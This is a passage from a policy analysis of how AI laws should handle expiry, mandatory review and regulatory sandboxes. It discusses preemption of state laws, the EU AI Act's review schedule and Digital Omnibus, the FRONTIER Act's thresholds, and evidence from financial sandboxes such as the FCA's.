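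Other critics have less faith in federal oversight. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objects to leaving oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

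An end date at least gives the states their powers back if the federal system fails. It also makes preemption less valuable to companies, which may have to prepare for state laws again after three years. It is doubtful that such a compromise wins votes. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) treats the three-year limit as a concession to opponents, but a commission of House Democrats still rejected the draft as a basis for dialogue. Trahan had already faced "significant pushback" over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

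The Senate had rejected a much broader ban in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Negotiators had cut the moratorium from ten years to five before the vote, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
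| Length | Ten years, then five | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties in return | Essentially none, according to Bullock | Transparency and audits for three years | Transparency and audits with no end date |
| Latest known status | Removed from the bill, July 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | In a House committee, September 2026 |

The moratorium still failed after its length was halved. This is only weak evidence about time limits, because the moratorium also covered far more laws and offered almost nothing in return. But opponents of all three proposals could reasonably care more about which laws they would lose than about how long they would lose them.

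### The term

A law's term should be long enough to gather evidence and short enough that the rule still fits the technology when it expires, but for AI these aims conflict.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would double ten times in three years, an increase of about a thousandfold. The best public models can now do some tasks that take a person 27 hours, and a thousand times that is about 14 years of full-time work.

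Evidence about audits will arrive much more slowly. The June draft requires the first audits within a year of the law's passage and later ones every six months. The last column of the table shows how many audits are due from each developer at least a year before expiry, in time for a report to the legislature.

| Term from passage | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Audits due a year before expiry |
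|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 0 |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 1,000 times | 3 |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000 times | 7 |

A thousandfold longer time horizon doesn't mean a thousandfold greater danger, because danger depends on what people use the models for and how well developers control them. The growth figures are also projections from a recent trend, and the longer-range ones deserve little trust. But even if doubling took twice as long, the horizon would grow 32 times in three years. A legislature passing an AI law therefore can't know much about the models the law will apply to when it expires.

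The audit schedule, by contrast, is probably optimistic. CAISI has to write rules for auditors before it can license them. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for this, but agencies often miss deadlines. For example, in December 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to prepare measures against state AI laws by March 11. According to Jung, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission still hadn't produced theirs in late June. If the first audits under a three-year law came a year late, each developer would have had only one audit by the time of the report.

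Drafters could solve part of this problem by counting the term from the date the first audits are due. If the Illinois law had a three-year limit running from its signing, nearly half the term would pass before the audits began in 2028. Federal preemption should start on the same day as the federal audits, so that state laws continue to apply until then.

A regulator can keep a duty up to date during its term by changing the computing threshold or the list of required tests, if the law lets it both tighten and loosen them. Preemption is harder to adjust because usually only Congress can change it. Fast progress is therefore a reason to set short terms for preemption and for duties that a regulator can't change, and to review a duty's technical details more often than the duty itself.

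In practice, political strength can matter more than any of this. The June draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which businesses want, by ten years to 2035, while the new duties for AI developers would last three years.

### The law that applies afterwards

An expiry clause should name the law that applies after it takes effect. When federal preemption ends, the state laws it blocked usually become enforceable again, because preemption doesn't repeal them. The June draft would forbid states from "continuing in effect" certain laws, which gives a company grounds to argue that the old laws ended permanently. A drafter can prevent a long court case by stating that suspended state laws apply again from a given date, and that states can't punish companies for what they did while the laws were suspended.

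States that have never passed such a law need a chance to prepare one before preemption ends. The June draft would stop states from even establishing laws on AI development, and the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adopting new duties on the subjects it covers. The Texas legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so if preemption ended in early 2030, Texas would have to wait until January 2031 or call a special session. A better clause would let states pass laws during the preemption, provided they take effect only after it ends.

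As Oh's model implies, the law that would apply after expiry also affects whether Congress renews the current one. Developers who expect to face three or more different state audit laws after expiry have a reason to support renewing the federal audits along with the preemption. If the expiry clause also cancelled the state laws, developers would do better to block renewal, because they would then owe no audits.

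### The report and the vote

The clause should name who will report to the legislature on how the law has worked, and when. The regulator knows most about the audits but may not want to recommend closing its own programme. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has less at stake but depends on the regulator's records. After CFATS ended, GAO found that the old inspection data were no longer usable. The law can assign the report to GAO and require the regulator to send it the audit data every year in a fixed format. If the report is due a year before expiry, Congress has time to hold hearings and amend the law instead of renewing it in a hurry.

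Congress normally renews a law by passing another bill, and one senator was able to block this for CFATS. Attaching the renewal to a spending bill avoids that problem, but Congress is then unlikely to examine the law seriously. A drafter can make the spending-bill route more likely by having the law expire on the same day as government funding, or make a separate bill more likely by choosing another date.

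The law could instead promise a separate vote on renewal, with limited debate and a deadline. Congress has used this procedure for trade agreements. It makes it harder for one senator to stop renewal, but it usually forbids amendments, so legislators who want to improve the audits can only accept or reject them. Either chamber can also change its own rules later, so the promise isn't binding.

A short automatic extension would help when the legislature runs out of time. For example, the law could continue for 90 days if the report is late. The extension should happen only once, or it will become a way to renew the law by default. Making the extension depend on a vote in one chamber would be risky at the federal level, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't change people's legal rights by itself.

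### Letting an evaluation decide

Manns (2025) discusses the contingent sunset, an alternative to the fixed date in which expiry depends on an evaluation. Underhill and Ayres tested one example, a conditional sunset. With a contingent sunset, the Frontier Audit Act might end in year three unless an official found that the audits had uncovered serious safety failures and led developers to fix them.

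If an evaluator decides whether a law continues, a good law can survive a deadlocked legislature. In the earlier calculation, the temporary audit law was worth $17.9 million over ten years if the legislature let 10 percent of good laws lapse and renewed 70 percent of bad ones. If an evaluator instead ended 15 percent of good laws but continued only 40 percent of bad ones, the law would be worth $25.9 million. But if the evaluator couldn't tell good laws from bad and continued 90 percent of both, it would be worth only $11.2 million, less than the $15.4 million for a permanent law.

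An evaluator of frontier audits might well be closer to the second case, since it is hard to tell from a period without disasters whether the audits prevented any. Companies would also lobby the evaluator instead of the legislature, and fewer people would notice. The clause must also settle what happens if no evaluation arrives. An agency could end the audits by doing nothing if the law expires unless an official approves it, but not if the law continues unless an official rejects it.

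The choice of evaluator has legal limits too. In 1892 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make tariffs depend on a finding by the president. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it ruled that the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove, could not decide on budget cuts. GAO can therefore advise on whether a federal law should continue, but an executive official would probably have to decide.

Contingent sunsets may work better for preemption than for audits, because the condition can be easy to check. For example, the preemption could end automatically if CAISI had licensed no auditors within 18 months, or if most large developers had missed their first audit. Nobody would need to judge whether the audits had made AI safer. States would regain their powers if the federal government failed to do what it had promised in exchange for them. A hostile administration could free the states by refusing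 to license auditors, but that is a smaller danger than letting it block both federal and state audits.

### Winding down

Companies and officials need to know what they still have to do after the law ends. A general federal statute preserves penalties for breaking a temporary federal law before it expires, unless that law provides otherwise. A developer that skipped the last audit required by such a law could therefore still owe a fine after it expires. State drafters should check whether their state has a similar statute and, if not, include the rule in the expiry clause.

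If an AI law protects auditors from lawsuits, its expiry clause should say whether they stay protected for past audits. The June draft would protect licensed auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Suppose an auditor approves a developer's precautions in year two, the law expires in year three, and the model causes a disaster in year four. If the protection ends with the audit duty, the auditor might be liable for work done while the protection applied. Auditors who foresaw this might refuse work near the expiry date or charge much more for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act avoids a similar problem by continuing to protect companies for what they did before it expired.

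The duty to keep records should also outlast the audits. Otherwise a developer could destroy its reports the day after the law expires, when Congress or a state might want to use them in deciding on a new law. After expiry, the regulator still needs staff and money to finish investigations, secure confidential files and give states the information they are entitled to see. Colorado gives its expiring agencies a year for this work.

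### A clause for the Frontier Audit Act

Suppose the Frontier Audit Act were a federal law that also preempted state audit laws. Its expiry clause could read:

1. Developers owe audits from one year after this Act becomes law. That duty ends three years after it begins.
2. The preemption of state audit laws begins and ends on the same days as the duty in paragraph 1. It ends early if the regulator has licensed no auditor within 18 months of this Act becoming law.
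3. States may pass audit laws at any time, to take effect when the preemption ends. Audit laws that it suspended apply again from that day, but only to later conduct.
4. The regulator must send its audit data to the Government Accountability Office every year. One year before the duty ends, that office must publish a report on what the audits found, what they cost and what developers changed.
5. If the report is late, the duty and the preemption continue for 90 days beyond their end date, once only.
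6. Developers and auditors must keep their records for five years after the duty ends. The regulator keeps the staff and powers it needs for one year to finish investigations and store its files.

Developers would probably object most to paragraph 2, because they could lose the preemption through a regulator's failure rather than their own. They could reduce that risk by pressing the regulator to license auditors on time.

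## How to write a mandatory review that leads to a decision

If the legislature is deadlocked, even a carefully drafted expiry clause can end good audits. A mandatory review avoids this because the law stays in force until the legislature changes it. But a review doesn't force a decision. The reviewer can report two years late, or legislators can leave the report unread, and developers will still face the same audit requirements.

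In the earlier calculation, the permanent audit law was worth $15.4 million and the temporary one $17.9 million. Adding a review to the permanent law would close that gap if it raised the legislature's chance of repealing wasteful audits from 10 to 17.5 percent. If the review raised the chance to 30 percent, the permanent law would be worth $22.1 million. A review that everyone ignores costs money and adds no value.

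Exemptions work the same way. Even if a review finds that a permanent ban on state AI laws is doing harm, the ban continues until Congress acts, so the companies it protects only have to prevent a vote to keep it.

### What the clause has to settle

A review clause for the Frontier Audit Act could read:

> Two years after the first audits are due, the Government Accountability Office must publish a report on how many safety failures the audits found, how many of those failures developers fixed, and what the audits cost. The regulator must send the office its audit data every year in a fixed format. Within 90 days of the report, the regulator must either propose changes to its rules and to the computing threshold, in either direction, or publish its reasons for keeping them. If the report is six months late, the regulator must make that decision without it.

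The clause requires numbers because a reviewer could answer a vaguer question, such as whether the Act is working well, by describing what everyone has been doing. Like the expiry clause, it names an outside reviewer and measures time from the first audits.

The format is fixed because audit results are hard to compare. In *MARLA*, a proposal for learning from the European Union's AI rules, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out that an engineer told to assess a system's robustness will look for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer reading the same requirement will think about obligations and the state of the art. For many properties of AI systems, nobody has agreed what score counts as compliance. The paper therefore calls for assessors to record how they turned each legal requirement into a test, along with the result. Without that record, a reviewer with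 fifty audit reports might not know whether two developers had passed the same test.

The last two sentences of the clause require the regulator to respond. American courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires by a set date, but they are reluctant to supervise a general duty to keep something under review. The legislature is harder to bind, because even if the clause required a committee hearing, nobody could force the committee to hold one.

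Mandatory reviews can go undone when missing the deadline has no consequence. In Britain, ministers who regulate businesses through secondary legislation usually have to publish a review within five years, but the regulations continue if they don't. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises these reviews, has complained that departments leave many of them undone. It helps if somebody outside the executive keeps track, as the European Parliament's research service does by publishing a running checklist of the review clauses in EU laws.

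### The review schedule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices and puts extra duties on high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out what it has to review on its *Article 112* page.

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
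| August 2, 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, extend transparency duties or improve supervision; progress on energy-efficiency standards |
| August 2, 2028, then every three years | Whether voluntary codes of conduct work |
| August 2, 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, needs more powers and resources |
| August 2, 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it |
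| August 2, 2031 | How enforcement has gone |

After these reviews, the Commission has to propose amendments to the Act only "if necessary" or "where appropriate", and it judges when that is.

The Commission can make some changes without new legislation, through delegated acts. Within the eight areas, it can add a high-risk use if the use is at least as dangerous as those already listed. It can remove one that no longer poses a high risk, provided that this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It can also change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block any of these changes by objecting within three months.

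Adding a ninth area requires ordinary legislation, as does changing the bans, the definition of an AI system or the dates when duties begin.

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, most of the Commission's powers to make delegated acts last for five years from August 2024. They then renew by default for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the powers beforehand, but they renew even if nobody reads the report. Default renewal avoids an accidental lapse, and it is less worrying here than it would be for a whole law because Parliament or the Council can revoke the powers at any time.

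### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives the results of the first yearly review of the AI Act. The Act took effect on August 1, 2024, so the review was arguably due by August 2025, but the report is dated May 20, 2026, more than nine months later.

The Commission asked member states for their views in May and June 2025, then held a public consultation that drew 547 responses. Just over 10 percent of respondents wanted more bans, and about 20 percent wanted changes to the list of high-risk uses. The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents from a database that the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development compiles mostly from news stories. Nearly half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, but some summaries were too short to show which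 rule, if any, applied. The incidents ran only to May 2025, so the newest was almost a year old by publication.

The Commission identified one clear gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. An existing ban on manipulative AI didn't cover these systems, because they don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. The Commission decided to keep monitoring most other subjects, including therapy chatbots and AI companions.

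It waited mainly because the rules had hardly begun to operate. The duties for high-risk uses did not yet apply, and enforcement of the bans would start only in August 2026. Most member states that took part said it was too early to change either list. A yearly review can reveal little about duties that do not yet apply.

### The revision that came from somewhere else

By the time the report appeared, the EU was negotiating the Act's largest revision so far, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), consultations had shown that member states were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires, and that technical standards for high-risk systems were missing. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and the Council approved the law on June 29, two years before the first of the main scheduled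 evaluations.

The Omnibus loosened the Act in some places and tightened it in others. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also delayed the deadline for national sandboxes. It replaced companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI with a duty to take measures to support that understanding. But it gave the AI Office new powers to inspect and fine, and it banned the two kinds of AI system that the Commission's report had identified.

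The yearly review deserves little credit for those bans. The report came out only four weeks before Parliament's vote, when legislators had probably settled most of the text. The European Union does mention, in explaining the bans, that the Act requires a regular review of its list of banned practices. During the negotiations, the Commission may also have used what it learned in 2025.

A deadline with consequences seems to have mattered more. If the Omnibus had failed, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, without the standards they needed to comply. The Omnibus took effect six days before that date, just over eight months after the Commission proposed it. The yearly review, which had no such deadline, took a year from the first meetings with member states to publication.

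The Omnibus did not move the main review dates, so the Commission will have much less evidence for those reviews. The table shows how long each set of duties will have applied by then.

| Duties | By the August 2028 reviews: original plan | Now | By the August 2029 evaluation: original plan | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 24 months | 8 months | 36 months | 20 months |
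| High-risk AI in regulated products | 12 months | None | 24 months | 12 months |

The reviews due in August 2028 must cover how member states have fined companies and whether the authorities have enough staff. The duties for products will begin on the same day those reviews are due. If the Act had set the review for two years after the high-risk duties begin, the review date would have moved with them.

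### How eight EU laws compare

In *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, compared the eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024 to see whether they can adapt to new technology. The laws are the AI Act, the Chips Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms.

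Schrepel read each law for fourteen features in four groups:

- **Monitoring:** whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether they get it in real time, and whether a computer can process it.
- **Triggers:** whether the law defines indicators that should prompt a change, sets dates for review, and makes the review compulsory.
- **Ways to change:** whether a change needs full legislation, what the Commission can do alone, which parts of the law it can change, and whether it can both tighten and loosen them.
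- **Learning:** whether some body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, and whether the law requires consultation and an impact assessment.

Nearly all of the eight laws set dates for review, typically every three to five years. They do worse on many of the other criteria, according to the figures in a shorter version, Schrepel (2025), *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*.

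| Feature | How many of the eight laws have it |
|---|---|
| A duty to collect data on the law's effects | About six |
| Reporting that a computer can process | Two |
| Defined indicators for judging the law | Two |
| Real-time monitoring | One, for very large platforms |
| Someone other than the Commission who can start a revision | None |

Six of the laws also use phrases such as "where appropriate", which make acting on the review optional. The review clauses of the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act don't mention proposals for amendment, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act isn't due until 2030.

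The AI Act's review provisions are better than most. A board of member states' representatives can recommend changes to the bans and the high-risk list, though only the Commission can propose them. Schrepel also credits the Act with defined indicators, which seems too generous, because it lists subjects for the Commission to review, such as fines and the number of companies entering the market, but sets no figure that would oblige the Commission to act.

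These results cover only what the laws contain, not whether anyone carried out the reviews or acted on them. The AI Act had more of these features than most of the other laws, but its largest revision so far went through ordinary legislation.

Schrepel's best example of why adaptability matters is the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Then ChatGPT showed that one model could serve all these purposes, and the European Parliament had to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel argues that the old structure would have stayed in place if the Act had already been in force. The Omnibus suggests that the EU can amend the Act in months when it wants to, but those amendments mostly changed dates and details, which is easier than replacing the principle a law is based on.

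The duty to respond in the clause above comes from one of Schrepel's remedies, which would require a reviewer to recommend specific changes or give reasons for keeping the rule as it is. Technical annexes might get such a review every year, working rules every three years and the core of the law every five. Companies may object that constant revision makes planning harder, especially for small firms without a legal department. Schrepel replies that outdated rules are costly too, and that companies can plan for changes if they know when reviews will happen and what would prompt a change.

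### Reviews that can move only one way

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of review. The first covers the minimum requirements for developers' risk plans, which an Under Secretary of Commerce would set by regulation, review at least once a year and update as "necessary or appropriate". The Under Secretary could make them stricter or looser after consulting the public, but would not have to explain a decision to leave them unchanged.

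The second is the review, every two years, of the coverage thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives would require the Under Secretary to publish a decision with reasons, which is close to the duty to respond that Schrepel recommends. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, and the review covers only "whether an increase is warranted".

This fits badly with the bill's own standard. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best separates the models and developers that present catastrophic risks from those that don't, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation, and the new model would fall outside the law. To keep covering models of that ability,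 the Under Secretary would have to lower the threshold to about 1.25 × 10²⁵.

There are also good reasons to raise a threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models will be well behind the frontier and fairly harmless. But the Under Secretary can't undo an increase. If the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10²⁷ in 2029 and someone builds a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2031, only Congress can bring that model under the law.

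A rule is reversible if the person who made a change can also take it back. An Under Secretary who can only raise the threshold cannot undo an increase that goes too far, but can correct an unnecessary delay by raising the threshold two years later. A careful official would therefore hesitate to raise it at all. Developers of harmless models might get relief sooner if the Under Secretary could also lower the threshold.

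Legislators may have wanted to stop a regulator from extending its own power to small companies and university laboratories. They could do that by setting a floor on the threshold. For instance, the Act could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as far as 10²⁵, and end each reduction after two years unless Congress confirmed it. The European method, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a change, would not work in the United States because the Supreme Court ruled against single-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*.

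### Reviews in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 depends on later revision more than most laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. The report concludes that California should not treat the law as final, and that the state will need better evaluations and enough information about serious incidents.

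The yearly review of definitions is modest for such an ambitious law. The first is due by January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology can suggest lowering or raising the computing threshold, which makes the review question fairer than the one in the FRONTIER Act, but the Legislature doesn't have to respond. A separate yearly report will summarise the safety incidents that developers have reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

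| Review | How often | What the reviewer can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Every year | Can add, change or remove uses within the eight areas |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Every year | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, requirements for risk plans | At least every year | Can tighten or loosen them |
| FRONTIER Act, thresholds | At least every two years | Can only raise them |
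| California SB 53, definitions | Every year | Nothing |

New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. The office will deal with the companies directly, so it should know more about how the law works than California's Department of Technology does. It will also have more reason to defend the law, because the office's work depends on it.

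Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will provide the most useful evidence for a review. But a company with weak standards can pass an audit, so reviewers of the law would have to judge whether the safety plans are any good. That would mean comparing the plans with each other and with the incidents that occurred. The best time to decide who will do this, and to guarantee them access to the full reports, is before the first audits begin.

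## How to run a regulatory sandbox, and what financial sandboxes achieved

A regulatory sandbox can sometimes show how a different rule would work, because a few firms may operate under that rule while everyone else follows the ordinary one. A review can show only how an existing rule has worked. Many programmes called sandboxes offer only advice, so they don't test a different rule.

### Three things called a sandbox

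In the simplest kind of sandbox, the regulator gives guidance and the law stays the same. Under the Frontier Audit Act, for example, officials might tell a developer whether its planned audit would meet the Act's requirements. The developer saves time and legal fees, and officials may discover that a rule confuses people, but nobody finds out what would happen under another rule.

A regulator can also promise not to enforce a rule against a particular firm. The rule remains law, so customers or other agencies may still be able to sue. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made such a promise to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. Its methods had raised concerns under fair lending laws. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reports that the bureau compared Upstart's model with a traditional one, and that Upstart's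 approved 27 percent more borrowers, at interest rates 16 percent lower.

A waiver stops a rule from applying to a firm, but a regulator can waive only rules that it controls. When the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) planned its sandbox in 2015, it had to ask which arrangements EU law required, because it could not change those.

A regulator can try out a different rule by granting waivers or enforcement relief, but not by issuing guidance. In the first year of its sandbox, the FCA mostly used another tool, restricted authorisation, a licence with lighter entry requirements that lets a firm do business only on the scale of its test. Restricted authorisation can show whether lighter requirements are enough for a small trial, but not whether the firm needs a licence at all.

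Guidance may be all that most firms need. The World Bank cites a survey in which regulators' advice offices had helped 2,163 firms and their sandboxes only 180. A regulator that wants to offer only guidance can open an advice office, which costs less than a sandbox and doesn't have to pick a few firms to help.

### Running a test from start to finish

A sandbox can go wrong at every step, often in ways that outsiders can see.

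| Step | Common failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Nobody says which rule is in doubt | The regulator counts the firms it admitted as its main result |
| Eligibility | The criteria are too strict or too vague | The sandbox is nearly empty, or rejected firms don't know why |
| Test plan | Nobody sets a measure of success in advance | The final report counts users but can't say whether they were better off |
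| Limits on customers and exposure | The test is too small to reveal rare harm | The regulator calls a product safe after a hundred people used it |
| Consumer protection | Customers bear the losses | Customers get a warning but no compensation |
| Monitoring | Officials rely on the firm's own account | Every published figure comes from the firm |
| Stopping conditions | Nobody decides in advance how much harm should end the test | Tests stop early for commercial reasons but never for safety |
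| Exit | Temporary terms become permanent | The regulator keeps extending them |
| Publication | The lessons stay inside the regulator | Firms leave with no change to any rule and no published findings |

The question should concern a specific rule. One of the World Bank's examples is whether peer-to-peer lenders should come under the rules for collective investment schemes. For the Frontier Audit Act, the question might be whether giving an auditor continuous access to a developer's safety records could replace the yearly audit. A developer could get a one-year waiver from the audit to test this.

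Regulators should also check that answering the question requires a test. In Singapore, 75 percent of sandbox applications ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without the sandbox. Morocco's central bank dropped its plan for a sandbox partly because most of the proposals it received were already legal. Others would have required a new banking law, so a firm could have passed its test and still been unable to operate.

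To join the British sandbox, a firm must work in or support UK financial services, offer something genuinely new that could benefit consumers, need a sandbox to test it, and be ready to start. In 2016, Australia tried letting any eligible firm begin after notifying the regulator, without a selection process, but the conditions were so narrow that only one start-up used the scheme in seven months. The government later doubled the maximum test period to 24 months and admitted more kinds of product. An international network of regulators also struggled to run cross-border tests, because firms had to meet every country's criteria. Allen (2025) reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that nine of the 38 applicants passed the assessment and two reached a live test.

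Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, also points out that volunteers aren't representative of their industry. Firms whose products already comply have no reason to join, and neither do firms that claim the rules don't apply to them. The developer that volunteers for continuous auditing is probably more careful than most, so a good result would reveal little about how a careless developer would behave.

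The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* call for a test plan with a timeline, measures of success, customer safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. They suggest a test of three to six months. Elsewhere, tests last from two weeks to two years, and the World Bank recommends three months to a year, with an option to extend. A plan also needs something to compare the results with. In the audit example, the regulator could order an ordinary audit at the end of the year to see whether the continuous auditor had missed anything.

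A limit on customers protects the public, but it can make a test too small to show that serious failures are rare. Australia allowed each firm up to 100 retail customers. If none of 100 customers comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, a firm would need about 3,000 customers and no harm to any of them. A small test can still show whether people understand a product.

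In the British sandbox, ordinary customers keep their right to complain to the financial ombudsman and to claim compensation if the firm fails. The Financial Conduct Authority also adds safeguards to suit each test. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing, and a qualified adviser had to check some automated financial advice. The World Bank found no recorded consumer complaint against a sandbox firm in any country. The lack of complaints is reassuring only if customers knew they were in a test and where to complain, so the World Bank suggests surveying them afterwards.

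Monitoring takes more staff than regulators expect. The FCA assigns each firm a case officer and had nearly 100 people working on financial technology. Estimates of a sandbox's cost range from $25,000 to $1 million. Allen cites a 2019 report in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed. Officials may also miss unfamiliar dangers. Doug Sarro, a law professor who studied Canada's sandboxes for crypto trading platforms, found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after serious harm had attracted public attention.

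Every firm in the British sandbox must have a plan for closing its test at any point. In the first year, one firm used its plan because too few customers had signed up. These plans work better if they set conditions for closing the test. For example, the audit waiver could end immediately if the developer blocked the auditor's access, or if the auditor found a serious safety failure that the developer had hidden.

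When a test ends, the regulator has to decide what to do about the rule as well as the firm. Colombia gives successful firms a two-year licence while it considers whether to change its rules permanently. Sarro found that regulators in Canada kept using sandbox terms to oversee trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. By 2020, Rwanda's central bank had kept a payments company in its sandbox for almost two years, and it was still unclear whether the company would need a new type of licence.

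Each firm in the British sandbox has to send the FCA a final report, and in 2017 the FCA became the first regulator to publish results from its sandbox. It has since been less open about basic figures. After it began accepting applications year-round in 2021, its website listed the firms it admitted but not how many had applied. The FCA released those numbers in May 2026 in reply to a freedom of information request.

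### What the British sandbox did for firms

The reply, the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), covers the sandbox's whole history. The table leaves out January to March 2024, for which there is no separate figure.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last round, to the end of 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
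| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some of the latest applicants were still waiting for a decision, so the last share may rise. These figures include 55 acceptances in the first two rounds, compared with 50 in the FCA's 2017 report. Even in Britain, the sandbox is a small part of the help firms get. By the end of 2022 the regulator had supported 867 firms, but only 168 firms and products had entered the sandbox, according to the FCA's *Innovation Hub*.

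According to the 2017 report, three-quarters of the 24 firms in the first round completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40 percent of the firms that finished (about seven) had received investment during or after the test. The report has no comparison group, and firms that are new, useful and ready to test might have found investors anyway.

Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors tried to deal with this problem in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). Because firms entered the British sandbox at different times, the researchers could compare the money each firm raised before and after entry with the money raised over the same period by firms that had not entered. Entry increased the amount of capital firms raised by about 15 percent and their probability of raising any by about 50 percent. Firms that entered were also more likely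 to survive and to obtain patents.

This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the firms, such as a better founder. It can't fully remove selection bias, because the FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and a firm at that stage may be about to attract investors whether or not it enters the sandbox.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) got a different result in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They matched each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. Their fundraising analysis covers 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched ones.

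| Group | Chance of raising money in a given quarter |
|---|---|
| Matched firms | 12.8% |
| Sandbox firms, all quarters | 17.4% |
| Sandbox firms before entry | 19.6% |
| Sandbox firms after entry | 16.2% |

Sandbox firms raised money more often than the others, but no more often after entry than before. This suggests that the FCA admitted firms that were already doing well. However, the sample is small. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of entry between a fall of 8 percentage points and a rise of 6, so a modest benefit is possible. Hellmann and colleagues think their result may differ from Cornelli's partly because the two studies adjust differently for the characteristics of each firm.

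They also found signs of a benefit to the rest of the industry. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised money after a year. One possible reason is that competitors can copy an arrangement once they know the regulator accepts it. Hellmann and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they looked at two outcomes in nine quarters each. Only two of those 18 results are significant at the usual 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one.

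### Whether regulators learned anything

The best evidence on whether sandboxes change regulation is a survey of regulators. CGAP (a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people) and the World Bank Group (2019) contacted 62 financial regulators and got 31 responses, 27 of them complete. About half reported that live testing had led to a change in regulation, and 36 percent said it had led to a full licence for a firm. About 85 percent said the sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were appropriate.

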